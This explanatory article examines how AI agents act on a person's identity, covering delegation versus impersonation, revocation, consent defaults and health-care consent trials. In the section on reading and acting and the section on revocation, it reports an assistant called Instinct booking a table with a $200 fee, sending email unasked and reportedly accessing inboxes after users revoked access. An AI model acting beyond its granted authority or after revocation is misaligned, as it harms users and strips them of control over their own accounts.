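# Delegated authority and consent for AI agents acting on a person's identity

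## What it means for an AI agent to act in a person's name

An AI agent is software built on a language model that can act through other services as well as answer questions. A chatbot can draft an email, while an agent, as Bhatia explains in *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (2026), can look up the information the email needs, write it and send it. When an agent acts through someone's account, the people and companies it deals with usually treat its actions as that person's own. The person in whose name an agent acts is called the principal. By late 2026, agents were booking medical appointments, sending mail, phoning call centres and navigating bank accounts, each time on authority that a principal had given them or that they had assumed they had.

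People have long asked how they should give that authority to human helpers, limit it and take it back. The question is harder with software agents because they work fast, can use the principal's own password, and take instructions in loose everyday language.

### Maria's errand

A hypothetical patient, Maria, tells her agent to move Thursday's clinic appointment to the following week, request a repeat of her blood pressure prescription, and pay the clinic's fee.

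Clinics handle many errands like this. Amazon's cloud business sells agents that answer clinics' phones. Its director of healthcare AI said customers report that up to 60% of patient calls concern routine matters such as bookings and refills (Kayser, 2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*). This is a vendor's figure and an upper bound. Maria's agent would be the caller, working for the patient, and some companies already accept such agents. Zocdoc, an American booking service, opened its platform in October 2026 to agents that register with it and obtain the patient's consent before they book or cancel. The company says agent traffic there had grown nearly thirty-fold since July (Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*).

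Each step of the errand needs different things:

| Step | Data the agent sees | Logins it uses | Power it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the appointment | The booking, the clinic's free slots, Maria's calendar | Patient portal or booking site; calendar account | To give up one slot and accept another |
| Request the repeat prescription | Drug, dose, date of last supply, pharmacy | Patient portal or pharmacy account | To make a request that a clinician will read as Maria's, including any answers about side effects |
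| Pay the fee | The bill; card or bank details | Clinic's payment page; card, wallet or bank account | To pay one stated sum to one payee, once |

The logins Maria's agent uses give it more access than her errand requires. A portal password that lets the agent move an appointment may also open her test results and her messages to her doctor. A bank login that can pay a forty-dollar fee can also do much more. Much of what follows concerns this excess access.

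### Four things that people run together

The *Glossary* of NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines authentication as the process by which a claimant demonstrates that they are an account's holder by showing control of something tied to the account, such as a password. A password proves this only while nobody else has it. The same glossary describes a login as a session between a person and a system, and specifies that a "subject" is a natural person. If an agent enters Maria's password, it passes the check, and the clinic wrongly concludes that Maria logged in.

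Authorization is deciding what someone may do once the service has established who they are. For example, a clinic can be certain that it is dealing with Maria and still not let her rewrite her drug list. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which writes login standards, describes the service's decision roughly as whether a particular agent may take a particular action for a particular person at that moment.

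American health law uses "authorization" differently. HHS, the US health department, describes an authorization under HIPAA, the main federal law on the privacy of health records, as a detailed document in which a patient permits a use or disclosure that the privacy rule does not otherwise allow. The patient gives this authorization, whereas in computing the service does, so a programmer and a hospital lawyer could discuss Maria's authorization without noticing that they mean different things.

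Consent is agreement to a use of data. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a summary by the board of European data protection authorities, lists four conditions for consent under the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, and all four must be met. The person must have a real choice, agree to a specific purpose, receive clear information beforehand, and signal agreement by an unmistakable act. For sensitive data, including health data, the person must also make an express statement. The person gives this kind of consent to an organisation, and it makes the organisation's use of the data lawful.

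Delegation gives an agent limited power to act for a principal while keeping the agent identifiable as a separate party. In impersonation, the agent acts through the principal's own login, and the service cannot tell the two apart. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for exchanging digital credentials, makes the same distinction. Under delegation, the agent "still has its own identity", and everyone understands that it represents somebody else. Under impersonation, it is indistinguishable from the person it represents. The standard adds that impersonation can be limited in scope or time, so its inherent problem is that others cannot see who is acting, however much power the agent has. An agent that has the principal's password also has broad power to act.

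If the clinic's log reads "Maria cancelled", nobody can later tell from the log whether Maria or her software did it. South calls for credentials that name both the person and the agent, so that every entry shows who gave the authority and which agent used it. An access token, a digital credential that a program shows to a service to prove what it may do, can carry both names.

A dispute in American banking in October 2026 shows why the distinctions between these terms matter. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that large banks had found outside agents inside customers' accounts, generally because the customers had handed over their usernames and passwords. One executive said the bank struggled to tell an agent with a customer's permission from one that had gone rogue. The White House adviser David Sacks replied that customers had shared the data willingly and that these were not cyberattacks.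 Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, an opinion piece by the head of an AI governance organisation, thinks each side has a point, and the four terms help explain why. The agents had authenticated, in a loose sense. The customers had agreed to share data, which was Sacks's point. The banks had not authorized the agents, since most banks' rules require customers to log in themselves. Many banks also had no way to check whether a customer had delegated any particular act inside the account.

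A principal's permission may not be enough, because the service also has to let the agent in. Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer says health systems face a choice between blocking patients' agents and building their own, according to *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026).

### Reading and acting

Permission to read gives an agent information, while permission to act lets it change the principal's position with other people, for example by incurring a debt, giving up a slot, or telling her doctor something. An agent can act on an instruction that the user meant only as permission to read. The investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, which led to a $200 cancellation fee that Yeh had never approved. Another investor, Katie Jacobs Stanton, said that Instinct had sent an email on her behalf without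 asking. Vogel relays both stories from the press, and two anecdotes about one product don't show how often such things happen. They do show that the mistake can occur when the user has in mind only a search or help with email, but the software can make commitments in the user's name.

Vogel concludes that permission to read an inbox should not automatically become permission to send from it. Similarly, Mills reports that most banks have allowed read-only access or are moving towards it, following the model of budgeting apps such as Quicken, which can see balances but cannot move money.

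Letting an agent read personal information is also risky, though, because a disclosed diagnosis can't be taken back the way a bank may reverse a payment. Once Maria's agent has read her drug list, the company that runs the agent may keep a copy, and what it may do with that copy depends on terms she probably skipped. Instinct's terms gave the company a broad, perpetual licence to train AI models on users' material, according to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise*.

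So the useful test for each power is whether someone can undo what the agent does with it, and how easily. Maria's fee is probably the easiest of her three steps to put right, since the clinic can refund it. The appointment is harder, because another patient may take the old slot within minutes, and a 2025 survey that Kayser cites found an average wait of 23.5 days for a nonurgent physical with a family doctor across US metropolitan areas. The prescription could be the hardest, although no money changes hands at that step. If the agent answers "no" to a question about side effects because it found none in her email, a clinician may renew a drug that she ought to stop taking.

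Data consent does not resolve these problems. Maria's consent to the agent reading her record could meet all the European conditions and still leave open whether she is bound by what the agent does next. Courts decide that under the law of agency, which deals with one party acting for another.

### Granting, limiting and ending authority

Three questions apply to every arrangement, whether the helper is a daughter, a records office or software: how the principal grants authority, what limits that authority, and how it ends.

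A grant is both the act of giving authority and the record of that act. When a person ticks a box or signs a form, they give authority and record it at the same time. But agents take instructions from speech, forwarded email threads or a photograph of an invoice, and South points out that these lack the explicit signals of consent that a button provides. The agent has to infer how much authority it has. If Maria says "sort out the clinic for next week", she may or may not mean to include the fee, and she hasn't said whether a different doctor will do.

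The scope of a grant sets which data the agent may use, which actions it may take, for what purpose and for how long. A tight scope for Maria would cover one booking, one drug and one payment no larger than the bill, and would expire that evening. She might prefer a standing permission, such as "renew my prescription whenever it runs low", which lets the agent act in future without asking her again. She would be spared a monthly chore, but the agent would keep requesting the drug after her circumstances changed, unless she remembered that the permission existed.

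Authority can end because the task is done, a date has passed, or the principal withdraws it early, which is called revocation. According to the EDPB summary, European law requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, and that the organisation then stop the processing concerned. But in software, a revocation may not take effect everywhere it should. South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem where one agent has passed part of its authority on to others, and suggests capping the number of operations a credential allows, which would limit the harm if revocation comes late.

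Instinct is again an example, and reports differ on what it did after users revoked its access. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an entry with a machine-written summary in its incident monitor, reports that the assistant continued to access inboxes. SC Media reports that it retained and summarised emails. Vogel mentions a tester who received an inbox summary hours after disconnecting her account, and another who could not get his data deleted. If the assistant still had access to the inbox, revocation failed. But a summary can also be written from stored copies, in which case revocation may have ended access and the tester needed a right to deletion as well. A person who presses "disconnect" is likely to think that it both ends access and deletes stored data. It also does not recall emails that have already been sent.

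### Defaults and the cost of asking

Many people make no choice, so they get the default. Opt-in requires a person to agree before something happens, while opt-out lets it happen unless the person objects. European consent is opt-in, and silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count, according to the EDPB summary. In the United States, the default for ordinary care is the opposite. HHS explains that clinics and insurers may ask for a patient's consent before using or disclosing records for treatment, payment and health care operations, but they don't have to, so records can be used and disclosed even if the patient says nothing.

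Defaults are unavoidable, and many are sensible; few patients would want to sign a form each time a surgeon sends notes to a ward. But whoever sets the default can gain from silence. Users who accepted Instinct's terms unread, for example, had granted its training licence. Settings can also change after people have made their choice. In June 2026 Google removed a control that had let website owners keep visitor data from its advertising network. Woollaston reports in *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* (2026) that the privacy vendor Privado then found 87% of the US sites it checked ignoring visitors' opt-out signals, up from 81% before the change. In Europe, it found 56% tracking people who had rejected cookies, up from 52%. A before-and-after comparison from a company with a product to sell is weak evidence that Google's change caused the rise. The starting figures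 are more troubling, because if four in five US sites already ignored the signal, opting out had little effect.

Regulators lean toward an obvious remedy, which is to ask people more often and more exactly. The EDPB summary calls for separate consents for separate purposes. The ICO's *What's new?*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, calls for more granular opt-ins and treats consent as an ongoing choice that people actively manage. But the number of decisions grows quickly. If Maria's errand touches five kinds of data and three recipients (the clinic, the pharmacy and the agent's maker), she has to make fifteen yes-or-no decisions, one for each pairing, before the agent has done anything. Adding a choice between "once" and "from now on" to each doubles that to thirty.

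People who face too many such questions stop deciding carefully, or never open the finer settings. This decline is called granularity fatigue, and agents make it worse because they take so many actions. In South's example, a marketing analyst tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, and that one sentence can produce hundreds of separate operations within seconds. Asking the analyst to approve each one would be unworkable, and people who face a stream of such requests start to approve them by reflex. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of thirty experts at a workshop in Valencia. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, they doubt that a person nominally in the loop provides oversight at all. Such a person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow, but may see only the final output, after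 the step that mattered.

Fatigue and exploited defaults reinforce each other. People who give up on the settings are left with the default, so a longer list of choices leaves more people on the default and makes it more valuable to whoever set it. A company could offer many controls in good faith and still end up with nearly all its users on the default, and a less scrupulous company could do this on purpose.

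### Why compare with health care

Most consent arrangements for agents are too new to have a track record, but health care has spent several decades trying opt-in and opt-out, item-by-item control, consent that people can revise over time, and access for relatives. Because these were tried on real patients, researchers could count how many people made a choice and what they chose. Health information is as sensitive as any that an agent will handle. Patients are also often ill, busy or old, so they are a fair test of any scheme that depends on careful reading.

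The comparison is weak in one important way, because most health regimes govern disclosure, but agents also act. According to HHS, a HIPAA authorization must describe the information, name who may release it and who may receive it, give an expiry date and, in some cases, state the purpose. Maria could use one to have the clinic send her drug list to the agent's maker until the end of the month. But the authorization does not cover what the recipient may then do in her name, such as cancel Thursday's appointment or spend forty dollars.

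Maria also has different reasons for choosing than a patient asked about secondary use of records, meaning use for purposes such as research or planning rather than the patient's own care. The patient gains little personally from either answer and can refuse without losing treatment. Maria wants her errand done, and it will not happen if she refuses access. That could make her read the request more carefully than the average patient reads a research form, or make her more willing to click through it. We cannot tell which from studies of health records. They are better evidence on whether people open fine-grained settings at all, and on how much a default determines the outcome among people who have not thought about the matter. The closest evidence health care has on acting in someone's name comes from relatives who log in to a patient's portal and write to the doctor as the patient.

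## A clinic in Indianapolis that let patients hide parts of their records

In 2013 a primary care clinic in Indianapolis let patients choose which of its doctors, nurses and other staff could see their electronic records, and enforced those choices for about five months. Earlier researchers had only asked patients what they would share. *Patient Preferences in Controlling Access to Their Electronic Health Records* (Schwartz, Caine and colleagues, 2014) describes this trial as the first in which patients' choices changed what their clinicians saw. The clinic belonged to Eskenazi Health, a public teaching hospital system. The Regenstrief Institute, a local research organisation, maintained the hospital's record viewer and rebuilt it for the trial. MedCity News, a trade outlet, reported that the work took three years and had a federal grant of $1.6 million.

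### The form and the warnings

A research assistant approached patients in the waiting room who had seen their primary care doctor at least twice in the past year. Interested patients went to a private room, heard the study explained and signed a consent form. They received a $50 gift card at the end. The assistant warned them that a restriction might keep a clinician from seeing something important to their care, and that clinicians could override any restriction if they felt it necessary.

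Patients then filled in a form with three parts. The first part, headed "Whose access would you like to restrict?", listed the names of the participating doctors, nurses and other staff, and patients could select individuals or a whole group. In the second part, patients could choose to hide nothing, everything, or any of five sensitive categories: sexually transmitted infections, HIV or AIDS, sexual health and pregnancy, drug or alcohol use, and mental health. In the third part, they could enter a range of ages, for example to hide information from their late teens.

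The designers spent many hours deciding whether to ask patients what they wanted to share or what they wanted to restrict. They decided that the wording should follow the default, as Leventhal, Cummins and colleagues (2014) explain in *Designing a System for Patients Controlling Providers' Access*. Clinicians at Eskenazi already had full access, and patients in focus groups expected them to have it, so the form asked what to restrict. If a patient selected nothing, clinicians could still see the whole record.

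A fourth-year medical student used a script to guide each patient through the form. Leventhal and colleagues report that the student did not explain how a restriction might affect care unless the patient asked. Few patients asked, and the student told them only that it could. Patients had heard about the risk in general terms when they enrolled, but they got little help with their specific choices. For example, nurses at the clinic used the record to renew doctors' prescriptions, and Schwartz and colleagues doubt that patients who blocked the nurses knew this.

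### What a restriction hid

The software tagged each diagnosis, test result and drug that belonged to a sensitive category, then hid the tagged items when a blocked clinician opened the record. It hid both negative and positive HIV tests, because hiding only the positive ones would have revealed them. Drugs with common uses outside the sensitive categories stayed visible.

The filter could not remove sensitive details from doctors' free-text notes. Leventhal and colleagues give the example of a fictitious patient who takes alprazolam, an anti-anxiety drug. When this patient hides mental health data, the pharmacy entries for the drug disappear, but three notes that mention it remain. When the patient hides everything, the screen is blank. The researchers did not tell patients that notes could still show information they had chosen to hide, because they thought the difference between coded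 data and notes would be hard to understand. This problem would matter more with an AI agent, since a language model can read every note in a long record, which a busy doctor is unlikely to do.

Clinicians knew that some patients might restrict access, but they did not know which ones, and nothing on the screen showed that data was missing. They could press a button labelled "Break Glass (Pt Preferences)" to display the full record for that session. The button appeared on every patient's record, so clinicians could not use it to tell who had hidden data. The software logged the date, time, patient, clinician and next screen viewed for each press.

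### What 105 patients chose

The researchers approached 139 eligible patients and enrolled 105. Of these, 104 had information on file in at least one of the five sensitive categories, so nearly everyone had something that the finer settings could hide. Sixty patients restricted nothing and 45 restricted at least one person. The detailed counts that Schwartz and colleagues published allow a closer breakdown:

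| Choice | Patients |
|---|---|
| Restricted nobody | 60 |
| Hid the whole record from everyone listed | 5 |
| Hid the whole record from one or two entire groups (doctors, nurses or other staff) | 12 |
| Hid the whole record from some people, but treated individuals within a group differently | 19 |
| Hid only part of the record from at least some people | 9 |

Only the nine patients in the last row used the finer choices about data. Four of them hid mental health information, three hid drug or alcohol use, and one of these patients also hid sexual health and sexually transmitted infections. Four set a time period (Leventhal and colleagues report three). Nobody used the HIV category, although 52 patients had an HIV test or other HIV-related data on file.

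The other 36 hid the whole record from the people they chose. Of these, 19 let one or a few individuals see everything while blocking others in the same group, and 14 restricted only nurses or other staff, leaving every doctor's access unchanged. Patients used fine-grained control more to choose who could see their records than to choose which types of data to hide.

MedCity News, citing the Regenstrief Institute, and Medical Economics, in *There's a Cost to Patients Withholding EHR Information*, put the share of patients who restricted access at 49%, while Schwartz and colleagues report 43%. Leventhal and colleagues say that slightly more than half of patients left everything open, which fits either figure. Tierney, Alpert and colleagues (2015), in *Provider Responses to Patients Controlling Access to their Electronic Health Records*, report that 43 of the 92 patients who returned to the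 clinic, or 47%, had hidden data. William Tierney, the physician who led the trial, discussed a figure of 57% with fully open records in HCPLive's *Q&A With William Tierney From Regenstrief Institute*, which matches the 43% from Schwartz and colleagues.

The origin of the 49% is unclear. The number 49 appears elsewhere in the results, as the count of returning patients who had hidden nothing and as the percentage who thought restrictions could affect their relationship with clinicians, so someone may have mixed up two figures. The 43% is the better figure because it comes with a full count of the patients who made each choice.

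MedCity News also reported that patients mostly withheld information about past drug use, mental health or sexually transmitted diseases. That claim is more misleading than the six-point difference, because only six patients singled out any sensitive category and the researchers did not record why the others hid everything.

### Why so few used the finer settings

Patients could hide everything by ticking one checkbox. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that this simplicity made the option attractive, especially to patients who were worried about one matter and unsure which category it fell under. Shteyler (2015), in *Should patients be able to limit doctor access to medical records?*, also thinks some patients may have preferred one button to sifting through their data.

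Ease can't be the whole explanation, because 19 patients took the trouble to distinguish between individuals. They may have known more about the staff than about their records. Shteyler cites a preliminary survey in which half the patients did not know what their electronic record contained, and only a tenth had access to it. Most patients at the clinic did know their own doctor and nurses by name. A patient can sensibly give her own doctor access and deny it to seven strangers without knowing what is in the file.

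Some patients probably misunderstood the form. Sixteen blocked every doctor, although in earlier interviews every patient was willing to share at least nonsensitive data with their primary care doctor. Schwartz and colleagues wonder whether some patients who blocked access thought they were granting it. A patient who made this mistake and selected only her own doctor would appear in the results as blocking one doctor and admitting the other seven, and none of the 36 shows that pattern. But a patient who selected "doctors" as a group, meaning to let them in, would look the same in the results as one who meant to shut them out.

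Another possibility is that some of the 16 wanted the clinician they usually saw to keep access. Eleven of the 16 left the record open to at least one nurse or other staff member, and the designers had classed nurse practitioners and physician assistants as "other staff".

In a survey taken right after they completed the form, 95% of patients agreed that the process was easy and 96% that they understood what information was in their record. The second answer is hard to believe given the preliminary survey, because the form showed them only a list of categories. People who have just finished a task with a friendly helper may also be reluctant to say it confused them.

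The 60 patients who restricted nothing may have done so mainly because they trusted the clinic, which they had visited before, or because leaving the record open was the default and let them avoid a decision. Some may also have feared offending clinicians, as nearly half of all patients agreed that restricting access could affect the relationship. Shteyler suggests that distrust lay behind many of the restrictions, and notes that 58% of patients thought the law did not protect their medical information well enough. The trial cannot separate these motives. A second group, whose records stayed closed until they opened them, would have shown how much the default contributed.

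The conditions were unusually favourable to careful choice. Each patient had a private room, a computer with the form already open, a helper and a payment, and all 105 completed the form. Only nine used the finer data settings, and fewer would probably find them on a phone's settings page without these advantages. However, the clinic served a population of low socioeconomic status, and patients elsewhere might choose differently.

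The trial is evidence about one part of granularity fatigue, which is that people may not use finer settings at all. Patients filled in the form in a single sitting, so the trial cannot show whether people become careless over weeks of repeated prompts, as users of AI agents may.

### What patients had said they wanted

Kelly Caine, one of the trial's researchers, had earlier interviewed 30 patients with Rima Hanania about sharing their records. Fierce Healthcare reported in *Patients want 'granular' privacy control of electronic health info* that all 30 preferred granular control. Compared with nine out of 105, this looks like a case of people asking for a feature and then not using it.

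The two studies offered different choices, however. The interviews covered many possible recipients, and patients' answers depended heavily on who would receive their records. About 77% of patients were most likely to share everything with their primary care doctor, according to a summary in *Behavioral Health Professionals' Perceptions on Patient-Controlled Granular Information Sharing (Part 1)* (Ivanova, Tang and colleagues, 2022). Leventhal and colleagues report that only 15 to 20% would have given researchers access. The Indianapolis form listed only the staff of one primary care clinic, the people with whom patients were most willing to share. One patient in the trial asked why a podiatrist should have access to mental health records, Medical Economics reports. The form would have let the patient block the podiatrist only if the podiatrist worked at the clinic.

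The gap between how many patients wanted control and how many used it remains, but it is smaller than the headline numbers suggest. After filling in the form, 94% of patients agreed that it was good to control who sees their information, although most had just chosen to restrict nobody. Part of the gap may also arise because patients valued being able to refuse, even if they had nothing to refuse that day. Removing the controls because few people used them would take away something patients said they wanted. If the controls were the main protection, though, most patients would be unprotected.

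### Clinicians and the override

Eight of the clinic's nine doctors and all 23 other staff took part. Tierney and colleagues found that 54% of survey respondents thought patients should control who sees their records, while 58% believed that restrictions could harm the relationship with patients and 71% that the quality of care would suffer. Ivanova and colleagues note that only 24 people answered, so 54% is 13 people. Some clinicians evidently believed both that patients had a right to restrict access and that they would get worse care if they used it.

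Tierney objected as a practising doctor. He told Medical Economics that a patient who hides data is asking the physician to work "with one hand tied behind his back". He told MedCity News that a patient with a history of drug abuse could request the opioid OxyContin from a doctor who cannot see that history, and he asked whether patients who accept the risk would also give up their right to sue. Yet he accepted that some people on a care team do not need to see the whole record, and that patients who have no control may not tell their doctors sensitive things, which would also leave the record incomplete.

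During the study period, 92 of the 105 patients returned to the clinic, for a total of 261 visits, and clinicians viewed their records 126 times. Staff pressed the override button 102 times, but 92 of those presses were for patients outside the trial, who had no restrictions to override. The other ten were for six patients who had restricted access. Clinicians therefore overrode the choices of six of the 43 returning patients with hidden data, or 14%, and never pressed the button for the 49 returning patients who had hidden nothing. Tierney and colleagues put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at about 1%.

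Clinicians often did not open the record at all, and when they did, the screen did not indicate that items were missing. The low rate therefore does not show that they were content to work without the hidden data. However, the difference between the two groups suggests that they sometimes noticed the gaps. A blank record for a patient who has attended for years is a much more obvious clue than one missing diagnosis.

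The log identified the employee who made each override, whereas a clinic cannot tell whether Maria or her agent acted when the agent uses her password. But the log did not record the reason for the override, so a reviewer could not have told whether the employee had an urgent need or was just curious. An emergency override needs a recorded reason to remain an exception, because a restriction that staff can lift without explanation depends on their restraint.

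### Later studies of granular sharing

Ivanova and colleagues tested whether professionals would still support patient control after seeing a real case. They ran focus groups with 28 staff at two facilities that treat mental illness, addiction and other behavioral health conditions. The staff saw a record from which an actual patient had removed items, then the full record. On a five-point scale, agreement that it is "OK" for patients to control who sees what fell from 3.9 to 2.2, and agreement that patients understand what an electronic record is fell from 3.5 to 2.5. The researchers had predicted a decline, used one patient's choices and had no comparison group, so the example and the discussion may explain part of the shift. Still, as with the interviews and the trial, people judged granular control differently once they had a concrete case.

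That patient's choices came from a study by Soni and colleagues, in which 25 behavioral health patients sorted items from their own records. Ivanova and colleagues report that patients fully disagreed with professionals about an item's sensitivity in 19% of cases and partly disagreed in another 15%. Such disagreement is a problem for any form with fixed categories, like the one in Indianapolis. If a patient and the form's designer disagree about what counts as mental health information, the patient can select the box for that category and still share an item they meant to hide.

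People seem more inclined to share only some of their records when the recipient is outside their own care. Ivanova and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which 394 patients made detailed choices about sharing their records for research, and those choices varied widely. *Why patients are picky about what health data they're willing to share*, in Health Data Management, describes research on sharing with other institutions. About 73% were willing to share selectively, and most named at least one item they would withhold. The company behind an AI agent is also outside the patient's care, so these results may be a better guide to what people would want from an agent than patients' choices about their own clinic's staff.

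In *Patient Perceptions of Sensitive Genetic and Other Medical Information*, a 2025 survey of Japanese cancer survivors, most participants preferred that health care institutions decide and manage who could see highly sensitive information. Only 7% said they had volunteered such information to medical staff, though about half believed it was in their records. The survey used hypothetical scenarios, so it has the same weakness as the interviews before the Indianapolis trial. Much larger-scale evidence from actual use has to come from national systems such as Germany's, where patients can restrict individual documents.

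## Research studies that let participants change their consent over time

The choices in Indianapolis applied for only a few months, but medical researchers may want to use a person's data for decades, in studies that nobody has designed yet. Biobanks store blood, DNA and health information for such studies, and some now give participants an online account where they can change what they agreed to. Researchers can count how many people return to it. Those counts are relevant to standing permissions for AI agents, which people also have to remember to revisit.

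### Four models of consent

Under specific consent, researchers describe one study and ask people to agree to that study alone. Bruns and Winkler (*Dynamic consent*, 2024) consider this unworkable for biobanks, which would have to go back to every donor for each new use. Under broad consent, a person agrees once to certain kinds of future research and may withdraw at any time. Blanket consent covers all research.

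Dynamic consent uses an online account to keep participants informed and let them change their choices. In its strict version, researchers ask participants to accept or reject every new study. In its looser version, participants agree to a broad programme of research and use the account to adjust some of its terms.

Under meta-consent, people choose how and when researchers ask for their consent. *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (Ploug and Holm, 2017) proposes that each person pick specific consent, broad consent, blanket consent or refusal for each type of data and research. Someone could allow all public research without further questions but require a request for each commercial study. Ploug and Holm want to prevent routinisation, their term for giving or refusing consent out of habit.

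### The CHRIS study in South Tyrol

Between 2011 and 2018, the Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study enrolled 13,393 adults in an Alpine valley in northern Italy. Italian law required specific consent, renewed for new studies, and the researchers thought going back to everyone would cost too much. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers settled on broad consent to a few areas of research, such as heart disease, set detailed rules on who could use the data, and gave participants an online account where they could change their consent later.

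Participants watched a film about the study, talked to an assistant and completed the consent form on a screen. They had to answer every question. To join, they had to agree to the tests, sample storage and the drawing of family trees. They could choose freely on five other matters and change their minds later, online or by phone: sharing data with named partners, sharing it through research databases, being contacted again, what should happen to their data after death or incapacity, and which of their own results they wanted to hear about.

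Nearly everyone agreed to sharing, 99.7% with partners and 98.6% through databases. They differed more about what should happen if they died or lost capacity: 86.5% would let research continue, 8.7% wanted their data and samples anonymised, and 4.9% wanted them destroyed. About 1,800 people chose something other than the most permissive option. In Indianapolis, few patients used the finer data settings, which they could skip. The questions were too different to compare directly, but a compulsory question at least records the views of people who would never have opened a settings page.

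Only 22 participants, about one in 600, had changed any choice by 2018. They made 14 changes concerning results, nine concerning sharing, eight concerning death or incapacity and two concerning contact. The median change came 18 days after the original consent, although one came more than five years after. A change within three weeks looks more like second thoughts about the original answer than a reaction to something the researchers did later. Mascalzoni and colleagues do not report how many people logged in without changing their choices, or how many withdrew completely.

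Far more people stopped taking part without formally withdrawing. *Cohort Profile* (Lundin, Melotti and colleagues, 2025) reports that of the 3,832 people who joined between 2011 and 2013, about 67% returned for a follow-up visit, 21% (roughly 800 people) refused or did not respond, 8% could not be reached and 4% had died. Declining a hospital visit is weak evidence that someone objects to research on their data, and it does not count as withdrawal, which requires contacting the study centre. The original consent, which allows storage for 30 years, therefore remains in force for participants who never return. Similarly, people who stop using an AI agent without revoking its access leave their original authorization in place.

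### Who came back in other studies

Australian Genomics, a research network, tested an online consent tool called CTRL ("control") with people in a study of genetic heart conditions. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluation of CTRL* that only 91 of the study's 600 participants registered. According to *‘CTRL’*, an earlier description of the tool, participants had usually consented already and had to create the account themselves afterwards. Haas and colleagues think uptake was low partly because CTRL was offered as an optional extra. Nobody who registered came back to change a choice. Fifty-eight of those registered had asked to be told whenever researchers shared their data. The team emailed 50 of them when this happened, and none logged in again, perhaps because being told was enough for them.

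The network later adapted CTRL for a much larger project, Mackenzie's Mission, which screened couples for genes that could cause severe disease in their children. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, analysed the choices of 18,212 people. An optional page had ten questions, such as whether universities, governments or companies could use their data. People who skipped it gave broad consent elsewhere on the site.

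Whether people answered depended mostly on where the page was. On the main website they had to open it from a dashboard, and 22.6% of those who enrolled without help made at least one choice. Another 86 people, usually because of a technical fault, used a version that showed the same optional page as a step in enrolment, and 87.2% of them answered. All 132 people in a pilot group, who enrolled with a staff member beside them, also answered. These two groups were small and the researchers did not assign people at random, but the gap is very large. Also, 91% of the website users who made no choices had never opened the page, so their inaction doesn't show that they didn't care about the questions.

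Many of the people who gave only broad consent would probably have refused something if they had been shown the optional page. Only 34% of those who answered its questions agreed to commercial use, and 31% said yes to every question about organisations and types of research. The pilot group, in which everyone answered, said yes about as often (69% of answers, against 66% overall), which suggests that the refusals weren't just due to unusually cautious people seeking out the page.

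282 people changed their answers. About 61% of the changes on the website came within an hour of the first answer, most likely in the same session. Later, 42 people made changes in the week after receiving their genetic results, and 43 people, only about 0.2% of all participants, did so after an email warned everyone that their choices would soon become final.

RUDY, a British study of rare bone and blood vessel diseases, had recruited 380 people by March 2016. Javaid, Forestier-Zhang and colleagues (2016) report in *The RUDY study platform* that two of them had changed their consent, both to allow more, and one had withdrawn. A later paper, *The RUDY study*, describes these patients as a "uniquely motivated group" because so little is known about their illnesses. Even so, participants completed only 57% of the first questionnaires.

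| Study | People | Logged in more than once | Changed a choice | Withdrew from the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHRIS | 13,393 | Not reported | 22 | Not reported |
| CTRL pilot | 91 | 19 of 86 tracked | 0 | 2 others, whose accounts staff deleted |
| Mackenzie's Mission | 18,212 | Not reported | 282 | Not reported |
| RUDY | 380 | Not reported | 2 | 1 |

### A trial of meta-consent

Ploug and Holm built a phone app to find out whether people could use meta-consent. In 2016 a polling company invited 1,000 Danish adults to try it, and 221 completed it. The app explained the types of consent, then asked users to choose one for each of four types of data and five types of research. It also estimated how many future requests their choices would produce. Their choices for research were:

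| Type of research | Ask every time | Broad consent | Always allow | Never allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29.9% | 23.5% | 45.2% | 1.4% |
| Danish | 35.7% | 24.4% | 38.0% | 1.8% |
| Private non-commercial | 51.1% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 1.8% |
| International | 54.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 3.2% |
| Private commercial | 62.0% | 18.6% | 15.4% | 4.1% |

Few people refused outright, and participants distinguished clearly between types of research. More than three quarters found the app easy to use, and 89% thought it important that citizens have such choices. But the median user spent 30 seconds on the page with the five research choices, an average of six seconds per choice. Ploug and Holm did not test whether users understood the choices.

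The app was not connected to real health records, so the people who chose "ask every time" never had to answer any requests. The most important open question about meta-consent is whether they would have answered the tenth request as carefully as the first. Somebody also has to draw up the categories, a difficulty that *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* raises. Of the 1,000 people invited, 779 recorded no preference, so a national meta-consent scheme would still need a default for the data of people like them.

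### Does continuing choice build trust?

Supporters of dynamic consent expect people to trust a study more, and stay in it longer, if they can adjust their participation over time. CHRIS recruited a third more people than its target of 10,000, and Lundin and colleagues estimate that 43% of eligible adults took part. But local doctors supported the study, its staff spoke the valley's German dialect, and it had no comparison group without dynamic consent, so these figures don't show how much dynamic consent helped.

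In Eurac Research's *Things to know before participating in a medical study*, an interviewer asked Deborah Mascalzoni, who leads the ethics research at the institute behind CHRIS, how she knew that people would not have agreed anyway. She answered that more than half had joined a demanding Covid study when researchers contacted them again. Lundin and colleagues put participation in that study at 33.7% of the cohort. The higher figure may count only the people researchers contacted. Either way, the response shows goodwill towards CHRIS but doesn't show that the consent system produced it.

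Low withdrawal also occurs under broad consent. *Sustained agreement rates in the longitudinal assessment of lupus patients* found that only one of the patients it studied with lupus, an autoimmune disease, had withdrawn from a German rheumatology biobank that used broad consent. The CTRL pilot compared users of the tool with other participants in the same study and found no significant difference in trust, satisfaction or regret, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

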